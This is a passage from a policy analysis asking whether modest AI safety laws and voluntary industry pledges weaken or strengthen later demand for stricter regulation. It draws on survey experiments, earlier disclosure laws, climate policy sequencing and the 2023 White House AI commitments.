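The reminder itself didn't save any energy, and random assignment should have produced two groups that had done about the same amount at home. The difference in their answers therefore has to come from what was on their minds, not from how much of the problem remained. That is good evidence that a sense of progress can reduce support for policy by itself, though a feeling created by a survey question may fade soon after the survey ends.

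Landcare Research describes a similar result from a New Zealand survey experiment with 1,846 owners of lifestyle blocks, which are small rural properties. Owners who first read about how individual action to save energy and reduce waste helps the climate were less supportive of climate policy. The information had less effect on their support for biodiversity policy. The effect seems to depend on people seeing the small action and the large policy as answers to the same problem.

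*Moderating spillover*, by contrast, found that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. One condition for a reduction was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. Most of the direct costs of an AI safety law fall on companies, so voters may have less reason to use a small measure as an excuse to avoid a larger one. The Stanford experiments weaken this argument, because they found reduced demand for rules that would have applied to companies.

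Household behavior also differs from legislation. Someone who has turned down the heating has made a personal sacrifice and may feel they have done enough, whereas few voters made any sacrifice for SB 53.

### A nudge and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) compared two government policies, so their experiments are more relevant to modest laws. The small policy was a nudge, a change that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. It would have required large electricity providers to enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The large policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton.

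In the first experiment, participants imagined they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Choosing the nudge did not require giving up the tax, but support for the tax, alone or with the nudge, was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second.

Some later experiments asked participants to decide on one policy before hearing about the other. Some replaced climate policy with retirement policy, where the nudge was automatic enrollment in a workplace savings plan and the large policy was a higher social security tax.

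| Participants and policy | Support for the tax with no nudge available, or asked first | Support with the nudge available, or asked after it | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants, carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 800 online participants, carbon tax, standard description | 72% | 63% | No |
| Same experiment, costs of the tax emphasized | 46% | 38% | No |
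| 802 online participants, carbon tax, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Same experiment, retirement nudge instead | 44% | 44% | No |
| 1,208 online participants, carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Same experiment, social security tax | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 641 public policy graduates, carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Same experiment, social security tax | 64% | 54% | No |
| 757 participants, carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

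Several of the differences could individually be due to chance, but nearly all point the same way. When the researchers pooled the climate results, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. In the row with no difference, a retirement nudge did not change support for a carbon tax, so participants treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax and were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

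The public policy graduates are the group most like actual lawmakers. More than half had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, directly or indirectly. The effect was statistically significant for both taxes among those people alone, so training and experience evidently did little to prevent it.

Participants who decided on the nudge first were less likely to support the carbon tax afterwards, but deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at around 86%. Taken at face value, this suggests that advocates should ask for the large measure first, since doing so doesn't weaken support for the small one. California did roughly this with SB 1047 and SB 53, though not by design. However, real opponents also organize between the first request and the second, which survey participants cannot do.

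### What removed the effect

In the last experiment, the researchers tested two ways to keep the nudge from reducing support for the carbon tax. Support for the tax was 70% when participants considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Some of the participants who considered the nudge first also learned that it would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 72% of them supported the tax. Others learned that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% of them supported it. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

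On average, participants judged the nudge to be at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The researchers suspected motivated reasoning, in which people exaggerate what a painless policy can do because they don't want to pay for a painful one. But mistaken beliefs can't fully explain the drop in support for the tax, because the nudge also reduced support among people who knew that the tax was more effective.

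For an AI law, the equivalent of the first message would be a sponsor saying that publishing safety frameworks does only a little to prevent a catastrophe. Sponsors seldom say such things when their bills are signed, but the result suggests they could without losing support for them, at least among the public. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, makes the slightly different recommendation to present small actions as steps toward a larger goal.

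Raimi's advice carries more political risk because opponents will hear it too. Admitting that the measure is small doesn't announce a plan, although Volokh's suspicious opponents would probably infer one anyway. No experiment has compared how the two messages affect an organized opponent.

These results also fit poorly with the inoculation view as it applies to the public. If accepting a small policy made people more comfortable with government action, those who had just considered the nudge should have been more willing to adopt the tax, but they were less willing. The researchers also found no consistent difference between people who disliked government intervention and everyone else, so there is no sign that the nudge won over a group of skeptics. However, participants made both decisions within about five minutes. The inoculation view is about people living with a rule for years and finding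 that nothing terrible happens, which an online survey can't reproduce.

### Does the public lash back?

Testing the lightning-rod view requires a different experiment that shows people a policy success and checks whether they turn against the cause. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, did this for gay rights, where many scholars and journalists took backlash for granted. They defined opinion backlash as "a large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group" in response to an event that threatens the status quo.

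Participants read one of four invented news stories. In the first, a court in Oregon extended gay rights, and in the second, the state legislature did. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, which the control group read, was about gun control. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt toward gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how important the issue was to them.

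Two Supreme Court rulings in favor of gay rights provided a second test. The team surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, according to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. The Court issued the rulings on June 26, and the news covered them heavily. Within days, the researchers repeated the control survey on a new sample and compared the answers.

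Neither test produced any sign of backlash in the public as a whole. The team also found none among groups already inclined to dislike gays and lesbians, or among people with psychological traits that might make them lash out.

Same-sex marriage was a large change on a subject tied to religion and identity. If it didn't turn the public against gay rights, a law that makes a few AI companies publish documents seems very unlikely to turn the public against AI safety measures. The comparison is weaker, though, because people had held views on gay rights for years, and firm opinions are hard to move in any direction. Opinions about AI rules are newer and probably easier to change, including by a campaign against them.

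The evidence on gay rights is also more mixed than the experiments alone suggest. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) cite research that found lower public support for legal same-sex relations after the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bowers v. Hardwick* and *Lawrence v. Texas*, though they doubt that such shifts last. They also cite a study that found the 2015 ruling legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide did not change people's own opinions but made them more accepting of social norms that favored it. This is perhaps the best support in this literature for the idea that a law makes something seem normal, but the ruling was a large step rather than a modest one.

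### Backlash from the top

If the public didn't turn against gay rights, the ballot measures and the campaigns against judges still need explaining. Bishin and his co-authors think people use the word "backlash" for both a change in public opinion and elite mobilization, in which leaders of organizations, large donors and political strategists who already opposed a cause mobilize against it. Most of the mobilization against AI rules comes from elites.

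The researchers examined Iowa to tell the two apart. The state's supreme court legalized same-sex marriage in 2009, and in 2010 voters removed three of the justices, with about 45% voting to keep each one. No Iowa justice had lost a retention election in the 48 years since the state began holding them, and newspapers called the result a backlash.

The campaign against the three Iowa justices doesn't look like a public uprising, which should be funded by many small donations, mostly from people in the state. Six contributions totaling $990,851 funded the campaign, and only about 1% of the money came from within Iowa, compared with nearly 62% from in-state donors in comparable elections elsewhere between 2010 and 2014. The timing also looks wrong. The ruling came in April 2009, and nobody publicly tied it to the justices' election until August 2010, when a politician who had just lost the Republican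 primary for governor launched a campaign to remove them.

Only about 27% of Iowans had agreed with the ruling, so the campaign needed to get people who already disagreed to vote, rather than change minds. Its advertisements reminded voters to turn the ballot over because the judges were listed on the back.

This suggests a version of the lightning-rod view that is consistent with the null results, in which a law can give organized opponents an occasion to act even if it changes nobody's opinion. Bishin and colleagues describe how groups used each proposed gay rights law to raise money and to remind supporters of a threat. A modest law could serve that purpose nearly as well as an ambitious one, because groups can raise money to oppose a law without saying much about how large its fines are. But the same groups were constantly looking for openings and would probably have found others, so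 a law may affect when opposition becomes visible more than how much of it there is.

The researchers chose the Iowa election because people regarded it as a classic backlash. It shows that an apparent popular revolt can have just a few sponsors, but a single election can't show how often that happens.

### Experiments on AI

No experiment appears to have tested this question directly for AI. A direct test would involve telling some people about a modest AI law or company pledge and comparing their support for a stronger rule with that of people who were told nothing. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the question.

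Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, come closest to testing whether reassurance makes people complacent. They ran a preregistered online experiment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. But these messages were about the technology, and people may respond differently to news that the government has started to regulate it.

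The largest experiment tested which kinds of rules people prefer. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation did 12 percentage points better. The preference for government authority over self-regulation by companies was about a quarter as large. Respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and China preferred government authority, those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa showed no clear preference.

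Such a small gap might mean that a company program could satisfy many people who want AI regulated and care less about who regulates it. But Americans are suspicious of what the industry offers. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to judge proposals without telling them that any was already in force, so the results can't show whether an existing rule reduces demand for another.

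Two non-experimental surveys hint at how small steps might weaken demand for larger ones. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which used German data from 2023, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought existing policy was adequate. This would fit with a new law satisfying people by making policy look adequate, but people who dislike regulation may simply be quicker to call existing policy adequate. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in AI companies no longer had a significant effect on support for stronger regulation once the analysis controlled for perceived risk. A voluntary pledge might therefore reduce demand for strict rules only if it made AI seem less risky, and not if it merely improved the company's image.

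The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 57% of likely voters would ban local data centers if the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safety requirements. This is much weaker evidence of complacency than the carbon tax experiments provide. The poll forced people to pick one option, so a better alternative was bound to take votes from the ban. In the carbon tax experiments, people could have both policies, and support for the tax fell anyway.

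### Who the experiments leave out

All of these studies measure citizens, activists or officials. The opposition to AI safety rules has come mainly from companies, investors and party politicians, whose behavior can differ greatly from public opinion. In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies found that 57% of Americans opposed adding a ban on state AI regulation to a military spending bill, while 19% supported it. The White House backed the measure anyway. President Trump then issued an order against state AI laws, which an experiment on voters would have done little to predict. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes the order as delivering a key priority of the industry against the preference of voters.

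Companies also have lawyers and lobbyists to read bills, so they are unlikely to overrate a small rule the way participants overrated the nudge. They may watch the public's reaction closely, though. If a modest law satisfies voters, companies have less need to spend money opposing the next bill.

To learn how companies respond to disclosure laws, researchers have to study industries that have already been subject to them, because they can't randomly assign such a law to half of an industry and compare the two halves' lobbying budgets for ten years.

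## What happened to earlier disclosure laws and first climate measures

Companies often resist disclosure laws because they think the laws threaten their reputation, markets or political influence, as Fung, Graham and colleagues explained in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2003). The people who benefit from these laws are seldom organized enough to defend them. If no other factors mattered, opponents would gradually weaken most disclosure laws.

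Four American cases had very different outcomes. Opponents overturned Vermont's label for genetically modified food and a federal rule on payments by oil and mining companies. California's law on data breaches survived, and every other state copied it. Cigarette companies learned to use their warning label as protection against stronger rules. These cases are well known and were chosen for their different outcomes, so they probably leave out disclosure laws that nobody fought or copied. They can show how a small law affects later opposition, but not how often such laws raise or lower it.

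### Vermont's food label

In April 2014 Vermont's legislature voted to require a label on food made wholly or partly with genetic engineering, starting on July 1, 2016. The final votes were 28 to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House, according to Vermont Law School. Connecticut and Maine had already passed labeling laws, but Keller and Heckman's *Vermont Legislature Passes GMO Labeling Bill* (2014) explains that those would take effect only if neighboring states passed similar ones. Vermont's law had no such condition, so it would be the first to take effect.

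The label cost little to print, but food companies sell the same package in many states, so they would have to make special packages for one of the country's smallest markets or label their products everywhere. They also had reason to fear for their sales, because some shoppers would evidently pay to avoid genetically modified ingredients. JD Supra's *Regulating Your Grocery Cart* pointed out that organic producers were already marketing food as free of those ingredients and charging a hefty premium for it.

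On June 13, 2014, about seven weeks after the state House vote, the Grocery Manufacturers Association and three other trade groups sued to overturn Vermont's law as unconstitutional. They were still in court two years later, but by then the law's opponents were close to winning in Congress. After more than a year of failed attempts at compromise, the US House passed a federal labeling bill 306 to 117, according to Faegre Drinker's *Congress Passes GE Labeling Bill* (2016). President Obama signed it on July 29, 2016, immediately overriding Vermont's law, which had been in effect for four weeks.

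This is a very clear case of counter-mobilization, but the federal law did not return companies to their position before Vermont acted, when no federal law required a label. It required the Department of Agriculture to write a national disclosure standard, although, as Morgan Lewis' *New GMO Legislation Signed into Law* notes, it let companies choose among several ways of disclosing. The law was a loss for people who wanted plain words on every package, but a gain for people who wanted shoppers in the other 49 states to have some way of finding out whether food was genetically modified. They would probably not have got that from Congress that year without Vermont's law.

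### The payments rule that never took effect

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make oil, gas and mining companies report their payments to governments. Supporters hoped that publishing the payments would make corruption harder. The SEC issued a rule in 2012, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal court threw the rule out in 2013. The SEC adopted a second version in June 2016, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Approves Resolution to Rescind SEC's Resource Extraction Payments Disclosure Rule* (2017). It would have required companies to disclose any payment of $100,000 or more, beginning in 2019.

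The 2016 election gave opponents a much better chance to cancel the payments rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority in each house, and senators cannot filibuster. The House voted to cancel the rule on February 1, 2017, the Senate followed two days later, and President Trump signed the resolution on February 14. Dorsey & Whitney's *A Long and Winding Road Ends for Resource Extraction Disclosure* (2017) called the quick cancellation "somewhat ironic" after so many years of work.

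The SEC's rule on disclosing resource extraction payments may not count as a modest win by a strict definition, because it would have required companies to track and publish payments worldwide. The burden also varied, as some companies may have had to publish similar figures anyway. Weil's *President Trump Approves Repeal of SEC Resource Extraction Payment Disclosure Rule* (2017) reminded companies with securities listed in Europe to check the disclosure rules there.

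The repeal probably owed more to opportunity than to anything in the second version of the rule. Cleary Gottlieb's *Congress Rolls Back SEC Resource Extraction Payments Rule* (2017) attributes the rule's vulnerability to its "tortured history". If the 2012 version had survived in court, it would have been too old for Congress to cancel this way in 2017. When a measure leaves the details to an agency, opponents can fight it at the agency, in court and in Congress, which gives them several of the opportunities that Patashnik's theory requires.

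Even so, the opponents won only a partial victory. The Congressional Review Act bars an agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" as a canceled one, but Mondaq's *Repeal of Resource Extraction Disclosure Rule* notes that Dodd-Frank still required the SEC to adopt some rule. The SEC adopted a looser one in December 2020.

### California's data-breach law

In April 2002, somebody broke into a California state computer that held payroll information on all 265,000 state employees. The state found out on May 7 and told the employees two weeks later. State Senator Steve Peace then reworked an existing bill, SB 1386, in response. According to Skinner's *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (2003), the law requires state agencies and anyone doing business in California to promptly notify residents when an unauthorized person has probably obtained their personal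 information. Residents harmed by a failure to notify can sue.

The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents investment funds, wrote to Peace in June to express "strong opposition" to the bill. It predicted that the disclosure requirement would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without reducing identity theft. Credit card companies argued that customers did not need to hear about stolen card numbers because they were not liable for fraudulent charges. The bill still passed 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), and took effect in July 2003.

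The other states copied the law over the next 15 years. South Dakota and Alabama were the last, in 2018. *Data Breach Laws on the Books in Every State* (McDaniel and Lipscomb, 2018) noted that there was still no central federal law. Members of Congress had proposed national breach laws since the early 2000s, but Congress passed none that would have replaced the state laws.

Several features kept the cost of breach notification down. A company had to notify people only after a breach, and only if the stolen information was unencrypted, so it could largely avoid the duty by improving its security. If writing to everyone affected would cost more than $250,000, it could use a cheaper form of notice. With these exemptions, improving security was a better use of a company's money than campaigning for repeal.

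The law may also have created demand for more laws like it. Skinner wrote that merchants rarely told customers about breaches voluntarily, so before 2003 most people had little idea how common they were. Once companies had to send letters, large breaches became news stories, and legislators in other states could see that their own constituents had no right to be notified. This plausibly explains why the laws spread, though breaches were also becoming more common and states might have acted anyway. If this explanation is right, a law that requires companies to report incidents is more likely to build support than one that requires them to publish a plan, because incidents keep happening and most people never read plans.

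California had a harder time extending its own law. State Senator Joe Simitian wanted the notices to be clearer and more useful to recipients, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed his bills in 2008, 2009 and 2010. A new governor, Jerry Brown, signed Simitian's *SB 24* in August 2011. The legislature's passage of all three vetoed bills is evidence against a complacency effect, at least among lawmakers. The vetoes suggest that even a modest extension can be hard to enact after a state has had a disclosure law for years without conflict.

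### The cigarette label

In 1964, after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) planned to require health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. The industry mobilized before the rule could take effect. But according to a history in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, public concern and the FTC's plan had apparently convinced cigarette companies that Congress would act. They therefore had reason to hedge, as Meckling would expect of firms that expect regulation, and to work for a law they could accept.

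The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of July 1965 required every cigarette pack to carry a caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The FTC had originally wanted the label to mention death from cancer, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. The act required no warning in advertisements, and for four years it barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring other warnings. Health groups denounced it as too weak, and a New York Times editorial called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation".

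A health warning on the label could hurt sales, but the tobacco industry accepted it in exchange for a clause in the act that restricted other regulators and so removed the threat of something worse. Friedman, in a history of tobacco regulation for History.com, describes getting Congress to preempt those regulators as the industry's overall strategy.

The law did less to stop Congress itself. The four years ran out in mid-1969, and in 1970 Congress passed a second act that banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. According to EBSCO's summary, manufacturers agreed with the FTC in 1972 to put the health warning in print advertisements. In 1984 Congress required more specific warnings on packs. Friedman quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who thought the 1965 rules "very weak" but also proof that the political system could regulate a powerful industry.

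The 1965 cigarette labeling act barred states from requiring their own health warnings on packs, and Congress never gave that power back. In 2000 the Supreme Court cited the act among its reasons for ruling that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over tobacco. The weak label law therefore helped block some stronger rules for decades, because its text stood in their way. It delayed others for only a few years, since health advocates were free to come back and ask for more and did so.

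### What separates the outcomes

| Law | Time from passage to first duty | Could disclosure put off customers? | Could companies comply once for all states? | Did the law restrict other regulators? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont food label | 26 months | Yes, whenever they shopped | Only by labeling nationwide | No | Lawsuit, then a federal override with weaker disclosure |
| Oil and mining payments | About 8 years, counting from the 2010 statute | Very little | Yes, because the rule was federal | No | Lawsuit, cancellation, then a looser rule |
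| California breach notice | 9 months | Only after a breach | Mostly at first, less so as state laws multiplied | No | Copies in every state and no federal replacement |
| Cigarette label | 5 months | Yes, on every pack | Yes, because the law was federal | Yes | Industry acceptance, then stronger federal laws |

Harm to sales helps explain why food companies fought hard over a few printed words. It does not explain the opposition to the payments rule, since few drivers choose a gas station based on what its owner pays foreign governments. The broader list from Fung and colleagues fits better because it includes threats to a company's political influence. Oil companies depend heavily on good relations with the governments that own the oil.

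The usual complaint about state laws is that companies cannot follow 50 different rules. That could explain why Congress overrode a single state's food label, Vermont's, within weeks, but not why it left the breach laws alone. Saniuk-Heinig, Forbes and Scanlon, in a guide for privacy professionals, count 54 breach laws across the states and territories, with variations that complicate compliance. Such variation gives companies a respectable argument for preemption, but evidently the argument alone does not win enough votes. It may matter more that a company can handle the breach laws by following the strictest version everywhere, which means sending some extra letters after an accident. A food company that did the same had to put the unwelcome label on every box in the country.

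A clause that restricts other regulators seems to win an industry over, though only one of the four original laws, the cigarette act, had one. The drawback is that such a clause reduces opposition by giving opponents much of what they would otherwise have fought for.

The delays before these laws took effect may matter as much as any of this. Neither of the laws that opponents overturned had been in force for more than a month. Vermont gave companies two years' notice, which they used to fight the law in court and in Congress, and no oil company ever filed a report under the 2016 rule. Nobody had time to get used to either rule, so these two cases are a weak test of the inoculation view. The laws that lasted took effect within a few months of passing. With only four laws, this could be a coincidence. Strong opposition can also cause a long delay as well as result from one, and the lawsuit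 over the payments rule did cause one. But a long phase-in meant to soften opposition also gives opponents time to stop the rule from becoming normal.

By these tests, a law like SB 53 looks more like the breach law than the food label, because a company can publish one safety framework for all states and few people choose a chatbot by reading it. But SB 53's opponents expect it to lead to stricter regulation, whereas in 2002 hardly anyone thought that requiring letters to customers was a first step toward government approval of databases.

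### Cheap climate measures and the carbon price

Climate policy provides many more cases. Economists generally regard a carbon price, either a tax on emissions or a market in emission permits, as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but it is unpopular and industries fight it. Many governments began with subsidies and other measures that were easier to pass. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) argues that this order helped California and the European Union. The early policies built up companies with an interest in further climate action and made clean technology cheaper, so a later carbon price had more support and imposed lower costs. The paper also warns that the favored companies can keep too much of the money, and that early choices can lock a country into a poor path.

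*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a general framework in which policymakers use earlier measures to remove the barriers to stricter ones. The paper used Germany and California as examples. Both adopted carbon pricing, so these cases can show how the process might work but can't test whether it usually does.

An earlier study by Meckling and others counted 54 national and regional governments with some form of carbon pricing by 2013. E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best* reports that about two-thirds of them had first adopted a guaranteed price for renewable power, a renewable energy quota, or both. This count has a similar gap, because it leaves out governments that adopted the renewable policies but never went on to price carbon.

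In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) used data on the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted national climate policies into eight types, such as regulation, subsidies, information, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing, and into six sectors. For each pair of types, they calculated how often one was already in place in the year before the other first appeared, and compared this with the reverse. In the United States, for example, regulation came before voluntary programs in three sectors, and the two arrived in the same year in the other three. Regulation therefore scores 0.5 and voluntary programs score 0, so regulation counts as the earlier type. They combined these comparisons to rank the policy types from earliest to latest in each country.

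Carbon pricing was the last of eight types of climate policy to be adopted in 12 of the 15 countries that had it by the end of 2020. If the order were random, it would come last in about two. However, the 15 countries are not fully independent cases, because France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom all appear as adopting a carbon price in 2003 through the same EU decision, and the data also count the EU's other climate policies for each of them. Some of the earliest countries to tax carbon, including Sweden, Norway and Finland, are missing because the records of their other policies were incomplete.

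The economists then measured the size of each country's climate program by counting how many of the 48 combinations of policy type and sector it had used. They paired each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen country that had not yet adopted one, and repeated the pairing 1,000 times. On average, the adopters had used about 11 more combinations, a statistically significant difference. Countries with larger programs also tended to start with a higher carbon price, but that result depended more on which countries were in the sample.

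This evidence does not prove that the early measures made the carbon price possible, and Linsenmeier and his colleagues do not claim that it does. The link between program size and carbon pricing weakened when they controlled for factors such as income, education and fossil fuel reserves, so some countries are probably more inclined to adopt climate policies of all kinds. A government that already plans to price carbon may also introduce subsidies first to offset some of the burden, in which case the planned price led to the subsidies. And if governments adopt policies in order from easiest to hardest, the carbon price will come last even if the earlier steps did nothing to prepare for it.

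The order in which countries adopted the earlier policies also makes it harder to use this study to defend soft first steps. Binding regulation was among the first types adopted, and voluntary agreements usually came later. The successful sequences therefore began with rules and subsidies that covered part of the problem, not with voluntary agreements. Subsidies work politically because they create companies that want the policy to continue, and a disclosure law creates few of those.

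### Voters, and the American test

Sequencing might also change what voters think. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a national vote on a stricter climate law. Each voter rated randomly varied packages of carbon taxes. Voters who said that existing rewards for climate-friendly behavior had influenced them were more supportive of higher carbon prices. Voters who lived near more electric-car charging stations were also more supportive, but only of higher carbon prices on transport. The link between existing rewards and support was especially strong among conservatives and people who did not consider climate change an important issue.

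The researchers assigned the tax packages at random, but they could not assign people's past experiences, so they describe their main results as correlations. People who already like climate policy may be more willing to say it has influenced them. The finding still contrasts with the experiments in which a green energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax. Both results could hold if people support a larger policy less after merely hearing about a small one, but more after benefiting from the small one for years. No study has followed the same people long enough to test this.

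Swiss referendum results were less encouraging. Switzerland had subsidized renewable energy for more than a decade, yet 51.6% of voters rejected the stricter law in 2021. The government went back to subsidies, and 59.1% of voters approved a subsidy-based climate law in 2023. Voters kept accepting the popular measures, but this did not lead them to accept the costly one, as it was supposed to.

The United States tried something similar on a much larger scale with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which relied on clean energy subsidies. Legal Planet's *The Inflation Reduction Act and the Sequencing of Climate Policy* (2022) defended the act on the grounds that subsidies generally come before carbon pricing, and that a carbon price passed too early, against stiff opposition, often ends up as a token price full of loopholes. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) judged the results mixed and reported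 that some prominent scholars, including former Biden climate officials, wanted to return to carbon pricing. Congress had already cut many of the act's tax credits in July 2025. The subsidies had created companies with a reason to defend them, many in Republican districts, but those companies had less than three years to grow before Republicans took control.

Recent modeling studies reach different conclusions about what climate policy a government should adopt. A September 2025 study found that high carbon taxes risk a voter backlash that reverses them, and that mixtures of subsidies, regulations and moderate taxes hold up better (Carbon Pulse, *Voter backlash can derail carbon taxes, mixed climate policies more effective*, 2025). Researchers at Princeton and the University of California San Diego modeled the American energy system to 2050 and found that a government that begins with subsidies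 eventually needs a larger carbon penalty than one that imposes penalties from the start (ScienceBlog, *The Climate Policy Trap*). Peng, who worked on the Princeton study, still thinks subsidies can be the right place to begin (*What About Emissions?*).

The Princeton model is about energy, and it assumes that a government can impose the larger penalty later, which is the hard part politically. If waiting makes the eventual rule more expensive, companies also have more reason to fight it, and the early measures have to win enough new supporters to offset that opposition.

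## Voluntary commitments and the 2023 executive order

The mildest AI policy measures have been voluntary promises. In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight promises about their most powerful models. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities before release (a practice called red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The other four promises were to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models could and couldn't do, research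 harms to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer. Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises. The promises would last until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so every company that signed accepted, at least on paper, that regulation might follow.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the big American developers, as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. They promised fewer things than the White House group, but more specific ones. Each company would publish a framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model. The frameworks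 were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several companies missed the deadline.

### How well companies kept the White House promises

The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check using material that each company had published by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the eight promises to write 30 yes-or-no questions, and two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

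The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the first group scored higher because the promises suited its business better.

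Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies got the points without making any models that produced either.

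A company could score low without breaking its word, because only one of the eight promises was to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to reveal how they protect their weights. High scores may not have resulted from the promises either. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, for example, but they needed to do that anyway to sell them. The pledges are a useful test of the lightning-rod view because they required so little that anyone who campaigned against them would have had to be worried about precedent or about the party in the White House.

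### The Biden order and who attacked it

President Biden made some of these promises mandatory on October 30, 2023. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and what its red-teaming found. No model was known to have used that much computing power at the time. A second requirement would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote in the August 2026 article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order contained only two principal categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies.

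The reporting duty alone was a modest win, but it took up only a few paragraphs of a very long order that also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and immigration. Some critics said that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act to regulate an industry. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said also imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The order he used to revoke it also canceled dozens of Biden's other actions.

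The platform didn't mention the companies' promises, and Wang and colleagues note that they stayed in place after the order was revoked. Biden's White House had obtained the promises, and they covered some of the same ground as the order, so opponents weren't attacking everything he had done on AI. However, a president can't revoke a promise that Google made, and a party has little to gain from campaigning against one. The order was a much better target because it had legal force and Biden's name on it, and it contained plenty that Republicans disliked for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Trump revoked so many orders at once that he would probably have revoked this one even if it had contained only the reporting duty.

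The reporting duty ended when the whole order was revoked, and the platform's complaint was about innovation and ideology, not about reporting safety test results to the government. This fits Leicht's argument about association better than the broader claim that any rule provokes opposition.

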